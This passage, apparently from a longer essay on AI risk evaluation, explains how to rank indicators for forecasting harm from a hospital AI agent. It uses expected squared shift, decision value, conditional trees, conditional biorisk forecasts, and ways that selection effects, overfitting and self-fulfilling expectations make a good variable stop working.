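This is probably the most relevant result for anyone planning to narrow a list of capabilities by expert vote. It supports the earlier preference for letting experts add items but not remove them, since removal did the clearer damage. But the team had a large set of known outcomes, which people assessing AI agents lack. With those outcomes, a statistical model could find useful variables that people had overlooked. Without them, there is no such model, and the real alternative to asking experts is to test whatever is easiest.

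The result also comes from predicting how people's lives turn out. Nobody understands why one family prospers and another doesn't as well as a pharmacist understands how too much potassium stops a heart. Experts may well choose better variables when they know the mechanism. That is a reason to ask them to explain how a failure would lead to harm, because this is harder to explain for a variable that merely sounds right.

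### How much would the answer change the forecast?

A variable is worth measuring if the result would change the forecast. Suppose experts give an agent a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in its first year. They consider two indicators, each with a 30% chance of being true. One is that the agent acts on more than 5% of odd potassium results, and the other is that it often misfiles notes.

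| | Odd results | Misfiled notes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the indicator comes true | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast if it does | 24% | 13% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 4% | about 8.7% |
| Expected squared shift | 0.0084 | about 0.0004 |

The last row measures how informative each indicator is. If *p* is the present forecast, *q* is the chance that the indicator comes true, and *a* and *b* are the forecasts if it does and doesn't, then

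**expected squared shift = q × (a − p)² + (1 − q) × (b − p)²**

For odd results, this is 0.3 × 0.14² + 0.7 × 0.06², or 0.0084. By this measure, the first indicator is about 22 times as informative as the second, although they are equally likely to come true and both point in the right direction.

The square has a practical meaning because forecasters are often scored on the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the experts' probabilities are right, a forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09. Knowing the first indicator would reduce that to 0.0816, a difference of exactly 0.0084.

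The organiser can also check whether an expert's forecasts are consistent. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one. Here 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% is 10%. If an expert says 24% and 9% instead, the average is 13.5%, and the organiser should ask which figure is wrong.

An indicator that could greatly change a forecast may still provide little information on average. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of finding something that would raise the forecast from 10% to 60%. Its expected squared shift is about 0.0025, less than a third of the first indicator's, because the test will almost certainly find nothing and barely change the forecast. The test may still be worth running if it takes few resources or if the accident would be catastrophic.

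The value of a test also depends on what the hospital would do with the result. Suppose using the agent for a year saves $150,000 and a serious accident costs $1 million. At a 10% risk of an accident, the hospital expects to gain $50,000, so it would use the agent. If the indicator about odd results came true, the risk would be 24%, and the hospital would expect to lose $90,000 and would not use the agent. Testing for this indicator has a 30% chance of preventing that loss, so the hospital should pay at most $27,000 for the test. Testing for the indicator about misfiled notes is worth nothing for this decision, because the hospital would use the agent whether the risk turned out to be 13% or 8.7%.

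Expected shifts measure how informative experts believe an indicator is, so they can be wrong in the same way the experts can. The Chapmans' psychologists, for example, would have said that unusual eyes should greatly change a forecast of suspiciousness. The only way to check such beliefs is to wait for outcomes. One agent would provide almost no evidence, so hospitals would have to pool their records. If the experts are right, 50 agents that do badly on odd results should cause about 12 serious accidents in their first year, compared with about two for 50 that do well.

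### Conditional trees

Indicators are rarely independent, so the value of one test can depend on the result of another. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute described using conditional trees to account for this. Experts name an earlier event that would change their forecast of a later outcome, then estimate the probability of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. For each of these branches, they then ask what else would change the forecast.

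In the hospital example, the next question might be whether the agent heeds the software's warnings. Suppose the agent handles odd results badly, and the experts think it is equally likely to heed warnings or ignore them. The forecast of 24% might then fall to 8% if it heeds them and rise to 40% if it doesn't. If the agent handles odd results well, the forecast of 4% might move only to 3% or 5%. The expected squared shift is 0.0256 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, so the hospital should first test how the agent handles odd results and pay for the second test only if it does badly. A simple ranking of capabilities can't show that the value of the second test depends on the result of the first.

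A tree with three yes-or-no questions already has eight possible endings, and experts have to imagine each combination of answers. It makes sense to extend only the branches where the forecast could still change a decision.

The institute has also used conditional forecasts for biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 2025 study that recruited both specialists and generalist forecasters, tied its forecasts to how well AI performs on a virology test. This variable is unusually concrete because evaluators can give the test to each new AI system. If a system reaches the specified level, the experts' forecast for that case already exists, so nobody has to assemble a new panel just before release.

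The condition still has to measure something relevant to the outcome. An AI can do well on a virology test without being able to help someone succeed in a laboratory, so an expert who thinks the two are only loosely related should change the forecast less. Experts who change their forecasts a lot take the test seriously, but they could be wrong about how well it predicts real help in the laboratory.

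A forecast for a fixed period also depends on when the condition comes true. Suppose the risk of an epidemic is 0.2% a year now and would be 1% a year once AI passed some test. If AI passes at the start of the fifth year, the risk over five years is 1.8%. If it passes immediately, the risk is 4.9%. Experts who were right about both annual figures could still badly underestimate the total if they expected AI to pass later than it did. Many forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated the pace of AI, so the timing may be the weakest part of such a forecast. It is best to publish the conditional forecasts separately, so that readers can put in their own dates.

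### When good variables stop working

A variable that predicts well now may stop doing so. Once the indicator about odd results has come true, the forecast is 24% and that indicator provides no further information. A test also stops being useful for forecasting once every agent does equally well on it.

Using a variable to choose agents can also make that variable look useless. Dawes notes that studies of university admissions can follow only the students who got in. Those students all had good scores, so differences in scores seem to matter little. The same would happen if hospitals bought only agents that did well on a dosing test. If scores on the test have a correlation of 0.6 with safety across all agents, but vary only a quarter as much among the agents that hospitals buy, the correlation among those agents would be about 0.18. An administrator might conclude that the test was a waste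 of money and drop it, which would let in agents that do badly on it. Hospitals should keep such a test as an entry requirement and look for other variables to distinguish between the agents that pass.

Relationships between variables can change too. Hogarth describes a 1979 study by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, who tried 22 forecasting methods on 111 series of business and economic data. A simple method that relied mainly on the latest few figures predicted better than sophisticated models that had fitted the earlier data more closely. Later contests with 1,001 and 3,003 series had similar results. The sophisticated models had fitted patterns in the past data that didn't last. A hospital that fits its weights closely to last year's agents could make the same mistake, especially if this year's agents run on different models.

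People who rely on a variable to predict an outcome may also affect that outcome. Dawes's example is a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, gives them less attention, and gets the small tips he predicted. If staff believe an agent is bad at unusual cases, they may give it vaguer instructions for those cases and then blame the agent for the results.

Dawes advises clinicians to write down their predictions about patients in advance, so that they can't remember only the successes. Before the agent starts work, a hospital could likewise record how much it expects each capability on its list to change the risk. It should do the same for some capabilities that the panel rejected, and test those too, at least briefly. Otherwise it couldn't discover that the panel had rejected a capability that predicts the risk.
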